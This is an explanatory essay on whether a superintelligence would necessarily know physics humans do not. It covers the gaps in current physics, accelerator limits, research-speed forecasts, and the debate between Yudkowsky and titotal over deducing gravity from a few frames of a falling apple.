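# Would a superintelligence know physics that humans do not, and can we say anything useful about it?

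## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including scientific research. Nobody has built one. People who try to work out what such a mind could do soon have to consider physics, because the laws of nature limit what any mind can do, and physicists know that their account of those laws is incomplete.

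People often make two claims together. The first, the knowledge claim, is that a superintelligence would necessarily know physics that humans do not. The second, the arbitrariness claim, is that speculation about the content of that physics is arbitrary, meaning that nobody has better grounds for one guess than for many incompatible ones.

A person can accept the knowledge claim without the arbitrariness claim, or the reverse. A cosmologist might think that a superintelligence would soon find out what dark matter is, and that astronomers have narrowed the candidates enough to make guesses about it respectable. She accepts the knowledge claim and rejects the arbitrariness claim. Her colleague thinks that guesses about undiscovered laws are worthless, but he also suspects that the remaining laws can be detected only at energies no machine will ever reach, which would leave a superintelligence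 as ignorant of them as we are. He holds the opposite pair of views. Both positions are consistent, because the knowledge claim is about what some future mind would know and the arbitrariness claim is about what humans have grounds to say now. Being sure that a superintelligence would know new physics is therefore no reason to favor a particular guess about what that physics is.

The argument for the knowledge claim starts from the gaps in present physics and a superintelligence's research ability. Many rival guesses fit the same evidence, which is the starting point of the argument for the arbitrariness claim. Both arguments depend on a few terms that people use loosely.

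### What counts as a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and put scientific creativity first among his examples. Under this definition, a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The mind need not be a computer. *What is "superintelligence"?*, on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers, says that a human with enough technological enhancement could count.

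In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defines a superintelligence more exactly, as something that in every cognitive domain is either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal. He adds "optimal" because perfect play is easy in games like tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room to do better. He also says a superintelligence would not know everything. It might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a human could not predict whether its estimate was too high or too low, because it would already have taken into account any reason the human could offer.

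These definitions all compare performance and don't specify which facts the mind knows, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence would know physics that humans do not needs a further step to get from ability to knowledge.

### What known physics covers

Known physics means the established theories as of 2026, mainly the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, within the range where experiments have tested them.

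The Standard Model, which physicists put together in the early 1970s, is a quantum theory of the smallest constituents of matter. *The Standard Model*, an overview from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lists twelve matter particles. Six are quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, and six are leptons, including the electron. The theory also covers three forces. Electromagnetism accounts for light, electricity and chemistry, the strong force holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Matter particles exert these forces on each other by exchanging other particles, such as the photon for electromagnetism. The last piece to be found was the Higgs boson, a particle associated with the mechanism that gives other elementary particles their mass. Two teams at CERN announced on 4 July 2012 that they had observed a particle consistent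 with it.

General relativity is the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In it, matter and energy curve space and time, and falling bodies follow the curvature. The theory accounts for the orbits of the planets, the bending of starlight near the Sun, black holes and the expansion of the universe. Engineers need it for satellite navigation because clocks in orbit run at a slightly different rate from clocks on the ground.

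As far as anyone has been able to check, these two theories cover everything that happens in a workshop, a living cell or a power station. The definition still needs to mention the tested range, because the theories may not hold outside it. Physicists have tested general relativity's predictions for the orbit of Mercury, but they are extrapolating when they apply the same equations to the centre of a black hole, and most physicists expect the equations to fail there.

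### The known gaps

In the 1930s the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky noticed that galaxies in the Coma cluster move faster than its visible matter can explain. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and her colleagues found a similar discrepancy inside individual galaxies. Astronomers attribute both discrepancies to dark matter, which has mass but does not noticeably absorb, reflect or give off light. NASA's *The Universe's Building Blocks* puts it at about 27 percent of the universe, against 5 percent for ordinary matter. Astronomers do not know what dark matter is made of, though they have ruled out the known particles of matter.

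In September 2026 the team behind LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector deep underground in South Dakota, reported what may be a first clue to the nature of dark matter. The detector recorded one particle interaction that could have come from a WIMP, a "weakly interacting massive particle", which has been a favourite candidate for dark matter for decades. One event is very little evidence, and both *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), an announcement from SLAC, one of the laboratories involved, and Conover's news report *Have scientists glimpsed the first dark matter particle?* (2026) caution that researchers need more data.

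The remaining 68 percent is dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Two teams discovered this acceleration in 1998 by observing exploding stars. The leading theory of cosmology treats dark energy as constant over time. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a roughly twenty-year project, do not quite fit that theory. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) describes survey results from millions of galaxies that also disagree with current theory. If they hold up, he writes, physicists might have to introduce particles beyond the Standard Model.

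Quantum gravity is a different sort of gap, because it comes from physicists' inability to combine two excellent theories rather than from an unexplained observation. The Standard Model leaves out gravity, and as CERN explains, nobody has managed to make general relativity mathematically compatible with it. Particle physicists can ignore the problem because gravity between single particles is too weak to matter. The conflict becomes serious where an enormous mass occupies a tiny space, as at the centre of a black hole or in the first instants after the Big Bang.

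Another open problem is the quantum measurement problem. In textbook quantum theory, the state of an unmeasured system changes smoothly and can combine several possibilities at once. Measurements follow a different rule, under which one definite result appears with a probability that physicists can calculate very accurately. The textbook theory does not specify which physical processes count as measurements, even though measuring devices are made of atoms like everything else. Physicists disagree about whether solving the problem requires a new law or a better understanding of the existing ones.

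CERN mentions two smaller puzzles that also belong on the list: why the antimatter that the Big Bang should have produced has disappeared, and why quarks and leptons come in three families with very different masses.

A gap in physics does not always mean there is a new law to find. Dark energy may turn out to be the cosmological constant, which Einstein's equations already allow, and some proposed solutions to the measurement problem add nothing to the equations of quantum mechanics. There may also be undiscovered laws that correspond to no puzzle anyone has noticed.

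### Unknown physics and unworked consequences

Unknown physics means laws, particles or forces that are not part of known physics. An example would be a new force that faintly attracts ordinary objects to each other, but only across distances much smaller than the width of a hair, and too weakly for any instrument to have detected it so far. Physicists would have to add something to their equations to describe it.

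Unworked consequences are facts and technologies that follow from known physics but that nobody has yet derived or built. One example might be a superconductor that works at room temperature. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but the confirmed ones need deep cold or enormous pressure. A material that needed neither would change electrical engineering, yet it could be an arrangement of familiar atoms whose electrons obey the quantum mechanics already in textbooks. Physicists have the equations but cannot solve them for so many electrons at once, and there are too many possible materials to try one by one.

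As a rough test, a piece of unknown physics is an unworked consequence if someone with unlimited patience and computing power could derive it from today's laws alone.

Chess shows how much there can be left to learn once all the rules are known. In 2017 the company DeepMind trained a program, AlphaZero, which learned the game without studying any human games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that after less than 24 hours of training, AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning champion program. Every beginner knows the rules of chess, so AlphaZero's advantage came entirely from consequences of those rules that other players had not worked out.

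A forecast that a superintelligence will build astonishing technology doesn't imply that it will know physics we don't. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, expects it to develop "all sorts of theoretically possible technologies" quickly, including molecular manufacturing, the copying of human brains into software, and self-replicating space probes. Whether or not he is right about the speed, none of these technologies requires a new law of physics.

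### What "necessarily" could mean

The claim that a superintelligence would necessarily know physics that humans do not could mean three things. It could mean that such knowledge is logically necessary, so that a superintelligence without it would be a contradiction in terms, like a triangle with four sides. A single coherent description of such a superintelligence would refute this version. The claim could also mean that such knowledge is practically certain, so that an exception is conceivable but nobody should plan for it, just as nobody plans for all the air in a room to gather in one corner. Or it could mean only that such knowledge is more likely than not.

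Calling a claim probable, practically certain or a truth of logic means very different things. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Someone with a credence of 80 percent in the knowledge claim thinks it is probable but not practically certain. No amount of evidence that a claim is probable can make it a truth of logic.

Whichever meaning they choose, they also need to specify how long the superintelligence has been running and what equipment it has. They could reasonably give the claim a probability of 5 percent for a superintelligence that has been running for ten minutes with only the contents of the internet to study, and 99 percent for one that has had a century to build telescopes and particle accelerators.

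Knowing a law is also different from being able to use it. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, and nobody has built a device that uses it outside a physics experiment. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* attributes a superintelligence's power to its inventions and resources as well as to how well it thinks. A new law of physics would bring it better inventions or more resources only if the law permitted something useful and the superintelligence had the means to build it.

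Prediction can fail even when the laws are known. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes this point about chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. A forecaster would need perfectly precise measurements to remove the uncertainty entirely, and those do not seem possible in our universe. People can also use a process without knowing the physics behind it, as smiths did when they made bronze for thousands of years without any theory of why metals bond.

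### A short public answer

*What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, a short answer for newcomers on AISafety.info, gives "the laws of physics" as the only hard limit on a superintelligent AI, but adds that our understanding of those laws may be incomplete or wrong. Newtonian gravity also had extensive observations behind it, until it failed to match experiment in some circumstances and Einstein replaced it. If a superintelligent AI found a similar discrepancy between physics as we understand it and physics as it is, it might be able to do things that we now believe to be impossible. The article's example is travel or communication faster than light, which would let the AI affect things outside its light cone, the region that a light signal sent from it could ever reach. Even if our present understanding of the limits is correct, the article notes, those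 limits leave room for nanotechnology and for Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy.

The writers distinguish faster-than-light travel, which would require unknown physics, from nanotechnology and Dyson spheres, which are consequences of known physics that have not yet been worked out. Their sentence about discovery uses "if" and "might", so it is weaker than even the probable version of the knowledge claim. They do not estimate how likely the discovery is, or explain why they chose faster-than-light travel from all the things we now think impossible.

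## The argument that a superintelligence would know more physics

The argument for the knowledge claim has five premises:

1. Present physics is incomplete.
2. Some physically possible inquiry could find at least part of what is missing.
3. Humans are not near the limit of ability at that kind of inquiry.
4. A superintelligence would undertake it.
5. A superintelligence would have the time and the means to succeed.

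If all five premises hold, a superintelligence would come to know physics that humans do not. It would need to discover only one law or particle that human physicists have not found, not a final theory of everything, so the second premise can hold even if most of the missing physics is never discovered.

### The fate of past theories

Dark matter and the conflict between general relativity and quantum theory are direct evidence for the first premise. Philosophers of science also have a more general argument, the pessimistic induction. Scientists have abandoned many theories that once worked very well, so they will probably abandon the present ones too.

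The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the best-known version in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, his list of successful but false theories included the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, the caloric theory of heat as a substance, and the ether that physicists once believed carried light waves. Laudan reckoned that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose entities we no longer believe in.

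Laudan's ratio has no clear source and depends on how one counts theories. He also chose his examples, all from before the twentieth century, instead of sampling at random. In 2013, Moti Mizrahi collected 124 mentions of theories, picked 40 at random, and found that scientists still accepted 72 percent of those 40 and had abandoned 15 percent. It is hard to draw firm conclusions from this either, because a survey in 1850 might also have found that scientists accepted most of the theories around them.

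Peter Lewis raised a statistical objection. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 theories are true, every true theory succeeds in experiments, and 5 percent of the false ones also succeed. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed, so only 29 percent of successful theories are true. Success is still a good test in this example, because it screens out 95 percent of the false theories. A long list of successful theories that turned out to be false may only mean that true theories used to be rare.

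Another reply is that old theories survive as approximations. In Newton's theory of gravity, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 arcseconds per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein kept that result, showed that Newton's law is a limiting case of his own, and explained the drift that Newton's theory could not. Astronomers still use the classical framework to predict eclipses, as *Reflections on the four facets of symmetry* (2011) points out, and expect better predictions to come mainly from better models of the planets.

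Physicists call a theory of this kind an effective theory because it is accurate within a range of energies and distances, whatever the deeper laws turn out to be. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) examines what follows if our best high-energy theories are all effective theories, valid only up to some energy. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) offers an optimistic counterpart to Laudan's argument, holding that physicists are very unlikely ever to discard a theory completely for one with less empirical success.

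The first premise holds whichever side is right. A pessimist expects physicists to replace the present theories and an optimist expects them to find the limits of those theories, so either way there is something left to discover. If the optimist is right, the possible discoveries are restricted, because any new law has to agree closely with the old ones wherever experiments have tested them.

### Laws that no experiment can reach

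A law of nature could have no effect that anyone could ever measure. Quantum gravity is the usual candidate, because its effects should become strong only near the Planck energy, about 10^28 electronvolts per particle. The largest accelerators on Earth give protons about 10^13 electronvolts, a million billion times less.

Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, argue that no accelerator could give a particle the Planck energy. In their simplest case, an electric field of strength E fills a region of size R and gives a particle of charge e an energy of about eER. The field also stores energy, roughly E²R³, and if it stores too much, the region collapses into a black hole. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant equal one, avoiding collapse requires E²R³ to be less than R times the square of the Planck energy, so ER must be less than the Planck energy.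 The charge of an electron is less than one in these units, so eER is also less than the Planck energy. A bigger machine doesn't help, because the limit is the same for every R.

A long, thin accelerator avoids that problem but has others. With the strongest fields that ordinary matter can withstand, it would have to be about 100 light years long. Casher and Nussinov calculate that the pipe would weigh at least 20,000 times as much as the Sun, and that the particle would have to stay on course to within a fraction of the width of an atom. Steering it would be nearly impossible, because a warning signal sent ahead at the speed of light would barely outrun the particle.

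Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, disagrees that nature forbids reaching the Planck energy. Casher and Nussinov had to assume that large amounts of matter cannot move at very nearly the speed of light, but astronomers have since found strong evidence that gamma-ray bursts throw out matter at such speeds. A particle accelerated inside such a flow could reach the Planck energy as measured from Earth. Lacki concludes that the energy is "technically allowed if extremely difficult".

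The difficulty is mostly that so few collisions would show any Planck-scale physics. Lacki estimates that only one in 10^41 would in a proton collider, and that getting a single one would take about a hundred times the energy contained in the Sun's mass. Colliding neutrinos would take far less energy, but still as much as is contained in about a tenth of the Moon's mass. A civilisation spread across a galaxy might manage this, but a superintelligence in its first few decades on Earth would not, so it would have to look for indirect evidence.

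The second premise needs only one accessible discovery, so an unreachable theory of quantum gravity would not refute it. Particle physicists' "nightmare scenario", in which nothing new appears between the energies of present colliders and the Planck energy, would threaten it. Dark matter must be made of something, but Lacki notes that there is no guarantee anyone can explain it without Planck-scale physics. If the event that LUX-ZEPLIN recorded turns out to be a dark matter particle, that fear will have been misplaced.

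### Horgan and the end of science

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the great discoveries are probably over. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, a summary of the book published by Edge, he says the main barrier to further progress is past success. Scientists have already mapped reality from quarks to galaxies, and he expects the map to hold up in a thousand years. Most remaining questions are either details or unanswerable, such as why the Big Bang happened. Physicists who want more than details have to turn to what he calls "ironic science", which is interesting but never converges on the truth. His main example is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. He says observing the strings directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around.

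People usually answer Horgan by saying that physicists thought the same a century earlier. He replies that they didn't, since physicists in the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He also thinks it is a mistake to assume that recent progress will continue indefinitely, because modern science is only a few hundred years old and its fastest progress may have been a fluke.

His record since then is mixed. About two decades later the mathematician Peter Woit, in *The End of (one type of) Physics*, called Horgan's prediction about physicists arguing over untestable theories "rather prescient". But Horgan ended his summary by hoping that someone would prove him wrong with a discovery as important as the expansion of the universe, and in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. Whether this proves him wrong depends on what dark energy, the name given to the cause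 of the speeding up, turns out to be.

Even if Horgan is right, a superintelligence may still know more physics than humans do. He predicts that there will be no more revolutions on the scale of quantum mechanics, but the claim requires only some new physics, such as a previously unknown particle. Several of the limits he describes are also human ones, including stingy politicians and brains that evolved for breeding rather than for finding deep truths. A superintelligence might escape both, though it would still face the physical limits.

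### How much room there is above human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, argue that machines could think far faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, compares transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a transistor can switch at least ten million times per neural spike. If doing the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a human. It would get through a forty-year research career in about a day and a half.

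The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not estimating what it would take to simulate a neuron in full, and that scientists do not agree on how many transistors it takes to model a neuron "deciding" whether to fire. They would be surprised if modeling that decision took many more than a thousand operations in series. Their point is about what physics permits, and the advantage would still be large if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

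Physics also limits fast minds, because signals between their parts can't travel faster than light. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) estimates that a mind thinking at human speed could span at most about 30,000 kilometres before those signals took too long. A mind 10,000 times faster could span at most about three kilometres, which is still enough room for a very large data centre.

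Besides speed, AI systems could have an advantage in the total amount of research they do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The number of AI systems that can run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because running them became about ten times more efficient and the computing capacity available for it grew 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at closer to the AI rate.

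Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel hinder one another. Allowing for both effects, Forethought calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. Forethought then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of about 1,000.

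This forecast covers technology as a whole, and fundamental physics may advance more slowly. Forethought expects high-energy particle physics to speed up less than most fields because its experiments are slow and expensive, and says the century of progress could happen even if particle physics made none. So a person could accept the forecast and still doubt that AI would discover a new particle in that decade. Forethought does expect such fields to benefit from better theory, new analysis of old data, and experiments that AI systems had spent the equivalent of millions of years planning.

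The third premise, which is only that better physicists than us are possible, seems safe. Human physicists already differ a great deal in ability, and it would be surprising if the best of them were as good as a physicist could be.

### Weinberg and Arkani-Hamed on a final theory

A superintelligence might also find laws that humans could not understand even with help. Overbye (2020) asked several physicists about this for *Can a Computer Devise a Theory of Everything?*, a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Steven Weinberg, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to build the Standard Model, called it "a troubling thought" that people might not be smart enough to understand the final theory. He suspected that in that case they would also not be smart enough to design a computer that could find it.

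Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, rejected the idea that a computer would find something too deep for humans to understand. Over the centuries, he said, the laws of nature have turned out to rest on fewer and simpler ideas, even if they are more abstract. He thought that Isaac Newton, brought back to life, would have no trouble catching up with modern physics, since many students do so in a four-year degree.

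Weinberg's suspicion is doubtful, because people can build machines that outperform them. The programmers who made AlphaZero could not have beaten it at chess. Earlier AI systems might also build a superintelligence, in which case humans would only need to be clever enough to build the first of those systems.

Centuries of physics support Arkani-Hamed's view, but he is generalising from the laws that humans managed to find. Any laws too complicated for us would be missing from his sample. He may still be right, but that would not weaken the claim that a superintelligence would know more physics. Understanding a theory is much easier than discovering it, as his example of the students shows, so a superintelligence could discover new physics first, and people could then learn it if the superintelligence chose to teach them.

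### Whether it would bother

A superintelligence would not by definition be interested in physics, but its operators might have it study the subject. Jesse Thaler, a particle physicist who directs an AI institute at MIT, told Overbye that within five to ten years he wanted to hand a machine the data and ask for the equation that replaces the Standard Model. A superintelligence that set its own goals might study physics to further them, but only if it expected new laws to be worth the effort of finding them. It might do better by working out more consequences of the laws it already knew.

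Some astronomers have speculated about how advanced minds behave to explain the Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of alien civilisations in a galaxy that seems to have had plenty of time to produce them. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers the least exciting explanation that is physically possible, a principle he calls "radical mundanity". He supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, all of which have reached a technological plateau. They may be well ahead of us, but they have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity, and their technology does not rely on unknown laws of physics. After meeting a few others, they lose interest in exploring.

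Corbet agrees that physics has major gaps and expects more surprises, but he doubts that filling the gaps would change technology much. If dark matter consists of WIMPs, for example, he sees no clear way to use that knowledge. The civilisations he describes could therefore know a good deal of physics that we don't without gaining any technology from it, which is compatible with the claim that a superintelligence would know more physics than humans do.

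Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, holds nearly the opposite view. Futurism reported his complaint that Corbet's paper "projects a very human-like apathy" onto the cosmos. Garrett's *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) suggests that post-biological civilisations advance so fast that they soon become undetectable to us. In its model, a civilisation is detectable for a time of ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α, where α is the growth rate of its technology, and Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology that our instruments can detect. His *SETI's blind spot* (2026) sets Kmax at a million times Kmin. Technology that doubles every 25 years then stays detectable for about 500 years, and technology that doubles in well under a year stays detectable for less than 20 years.

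Garrett quotes Carl Sagan's remark from 1973 that much more advanced civilisations will have "laws of nature currently inaccessible to us". His model assumes, without testing, that technology above the upper level depends on physical principles we don't know, and he works out how soon a civilisation would reach that level. The silence of the Galaxy fits Garrett's account and Corbet's equally well, and it also fits a galaxy with no other civilisations, so it is very weak evidence about whether advanced minds discover new physics.

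Lacki proposes curiosity as a reason to build enormous accelerators, and observes that for nobody to build one, every group in every civilisation must decide against it. Similarly, one superintelligence might well have no interest in physics, but if there were many, or if one ran for a long time under operators with varied interests, somebody would probably ask about it.

### Time and equipment

Whether the fifth premise is true depends almost entirely on the circumstances. The makers of a superintelligence might, for example, confine it to a data centre as a precaution, where it could study existing measurements but take no new ones. How much it could learn that way is uncertain.

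Fast thinking does not make an experiment run faster. If a detector has to run for three years to catch a few rare events, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human would experience the wait as 30,000 years. It could use that time to plan the next experiment extremely well. With several decades, money, and robots to build its instruments, it would be in a much better position than any human laboratory has been.

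### Which version of "necessarily" the premises support

These arguments do not show that a superintelligence would, by logical necessity, know more physics than humans. It is logically possible that its makers would switch it off after an hour, or that the remaining laws of physics show up only at the Planck energy.

The premises support the conclusion that superintelligences in general would, more likely than not, know physics that humans do not. The conclusion needs all five premises to hold, so small doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a credence of 90 percent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only 59 percent. With 99 percent for each premise, the conclusion gets 95 percent.

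Most of the doubt comes from the fourth and fifth premises, and we can remove it by assuming that the superintelligence has worked on physics for a century, wants answers, and can build whatever instruments it likes. The third premise is hard to deny and the first is nearly as secure, so the remaining doubt is whether any experiment could reveal something new. It seems likely that one could, because there are many separate puzzles and solving one would be enough. It is therefore reasonable to be practically certain that this superintelligence would know some new physics. The premises give much less support to the claim that it would have a final theory.

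## How much physics can be worked out from little data

How much new physics a superintelligence could find in existing measurements depends on how much a mind can infer from limited data. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a bold answer in his 2008 parable *That Alien Message*.

### What Yudkowsky claimed about the apple

In the story the average IQ is 140 and people as able as Einstein are common. One night some stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The pattern stops after a month and a half, when astronomers have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. After years of work two explanations remain. The bits could be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or they could be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second batch arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional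 explanation. Physicists have to make a major change to their equations after the third batch, but from the fifth onward the data look almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that humans, Einstein included, use very little of the information in what they see. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a credence in each hypothesis and revises it by the rules of probability as data come in. By the third frame, he writes, the superintelligence would have invented general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the first frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

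Yudkowsky claims that after a few frames of video, a superintelligence would have general relativity among its hypotheses, with enough credence to be worth keeping there. Similarly, a detective can put the butler on a list of suspects before finding any evidence against him. People often remember this as the much stronger claim that a superintelligence could deduce the laws of physics from those few frames.

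He accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and nothing can be learned from a bit about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He thinks these limits are far above anything human physicists achieve. The webcam certainly supplies enough bits. Three uncompressed frames from a basic model, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, and a law of physics takes far fewer to write down. But the frames can help identify the right theory of gravity only if some of those bits depend on which theory is true.

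### Weighing theories by their length

A Bayesian reasoner needs a credence in each theory before it sees any data. Yudkowsky has in mind a simplicity prior, a rule that gives a hypothesis more initial probability the shorter its full description is. If L(H) is the length in bits of the shortest description of hypothesis H, the rule is:

P(H) ∝ 2^(−L(H))

Each extra bit in a description halves its weight. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities. The length of a description depends on the language the reasoner writes it in.

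Solomonoff induction, the ideal Yudkowsky uses to set his theoretical limit, applies this rule to every hypothesis a computer program can express. No real machine can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which will finish running.

The data then change the odds. If a theory gives the observed data D a probability of P(D|H), someone who believes the theory can record those data in −log₂ P(D|H) bits, so a theory that predicts well makes the record short. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the theory for which the total is smallest:

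total = L(H) + L(D|H)

The first term is the length of the theory, and the second is the length of the data when encoded using the theory. Under the simplicity prior, the theory with the smallest total is also the most probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Newton's theory of gravity takes 500 bits to state and Einstein's takes 530. Before any data come in, the odds favour Newton by 2³⁰, or about a billion, to one. Astronomers then measure Mercury's position repeatedly. Newton's theory gives each result a probability of 1/32, which takes 5 bits to encode, and Einstein's gives it a probability of 1/4, which takes 2 bits.

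| Measurements | Newton's total (bits) | Einstein's total (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 530 | A billion to one for Newton |
| 10 | 550 | 550 | Even |
| 20 | 600 | 570 | A billion to one for Einstein |

If the odds against a longer theory start at a billion to one, twenty independent measurements that each favour it by about eight to one are enough to make the odds a billion to one in its favour. A Bayesian who starts out preferring short theories can therefore still learn that a complicated one is true.

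The same arithmetic counts against Yudkowsky's claim when the theories agree. If Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same pixels in a video of a falling apple, every frame adds the same number of bits to both totals, and the gap stays at 30 bits however long the video is. General relativity then keeps about a billionth of the credence that Newton's theory has. A mind that can track billions of hypotheses might call that "under consideration", but most people would not. If the gap were 3 bits, general relativity would have an eighth of the credence of Newton's theory and would clearly be under consideration, provided that Newton's theory was. So the claim depends on how long the two theories are, and on whether a falling apple would lead anyone to Newton's theory.

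### titotal's objections

A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The physicist takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the superintelligence's list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decently high likelihood. Yudkowsky claimed less than this, and the physicist admits that other readings are possible. The arguments still matter for Yudkowsky's weaker claim because they concern how much the frames would favor either theory over its rivals.

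titotal concedes a good deal at the start. The first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle shift more than points near its edge, and some patterns vanish at one side while new ones appear at the other. A clever enough mind could infer from this that it is seeing a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame allows it to consider acceleration.

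After that, progress slows because of underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit all the available data equally well. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and someone lets go of the apple at the first frame. The apple has fallen about half a centimetre by the second frame and about 2.2 centimetres by the third. These positions fit a constant acceleration, but so would any others, because some curve of constant acceleration passes through any three points on a graph of height against time. The superintelligence would need a fourth frame even to test the idea. Further frames would soon make it confident, but frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

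Even firm evidence that an object's acceleration is constant would not reveal the cause. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Objects might accelerate because of some unseen property like electric charge, or they might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple, with a centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. A reasoner that prefers short descriptions would not start with that explanation. Even if it suspected that masses attract each other, it would have no reason to think that the force weakens with the square of the distance rather than the cube, or that it weakens at all.

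Adding a second apple to the video makes Newton's theory look worse, because under his theory the apples attract each other, but they fall side by side without visibly moving together. titotal calculates that the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and that in empty space it would move them by the width of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds. That distance is about ten times too small, because the calculation does not divide the force by the apple's mass, but the corrected figure is still only about a millionth of a millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out moving air.

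The last objection involves tricking the reader. The post's pictures of the apple and the grass are both computer graphics, and neither program contained Newtonian gravity or general relativity. A programmer who wants an apple to fall can just make it accelerate downward. So no amount of intelligence could validly deduce either theory from those two images.

This refutes the claim that the frames imply general relativity, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's actual claim, because a hypothesis can be reasonable to consider even if it is false. Several commenters also thought that computer graphics reveal more than titotal allows, because somebody had to make them. A superintelligence could ask what kinds of universe produce minds that draw apples. One commenter argued that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples, since apples depend on chemistry, and that working out which simple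 laws permit life would favour quantum mechanics and general relativity over Newton. This is a real source of evidence in principle, but using it would require calculating what kinds of matter and life each candidate set of laws allows, and physicists cannot yet do this from the equations even for the laws they know.

### How many bits general relativity costs

The most interesting replies to *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* concerned the lengths of the theories. One commenter pointed out that, because Newton's law is a limiting case of general relativity, seeing objects obey it favours neither theory, and the shorter one stays ahead. Newton's looks shorter to us, but Einstein's equation is short too:

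R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = κ T_μν

The left side of Einstein's equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. The symbols stand for a lot of geometry, which one would have to define from scratch. But Newton's formula also relies on geometry that people forget to count because they are used to it, namely flat space and a universal time. The commenter suggested that a mind equally at home in curved and flat spaces might find the two theories about equally simple, or even prefer Einstein's.

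titotal found this hard to believe. Newton's theory needs far fewer symbols and much less computation, and anyone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, since a constant downward pull gives the same picture. The commenter answered that this confuses how short a law is with how fast a computer can run it. The theory of the strong nuclear force has a short and elegant equation that physicists can solve numerically only in some cases, and they do not think less of it for that. Later in the exchange the physicist allowed that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the equations of electromagnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. A mind with three frames of an apple knows none of that.

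Another commenter gave the example of Leibniz, who objected to Newton's absolute space during Newton's lifetime, without any new data. Specifying where the whole universe sits in absolute space adds to the theory's description length but predicts nothing. So a reasoner could find fault with Newton's theory by examining the theory alone. Finding the right replacement is harder, and it took two more centuries.

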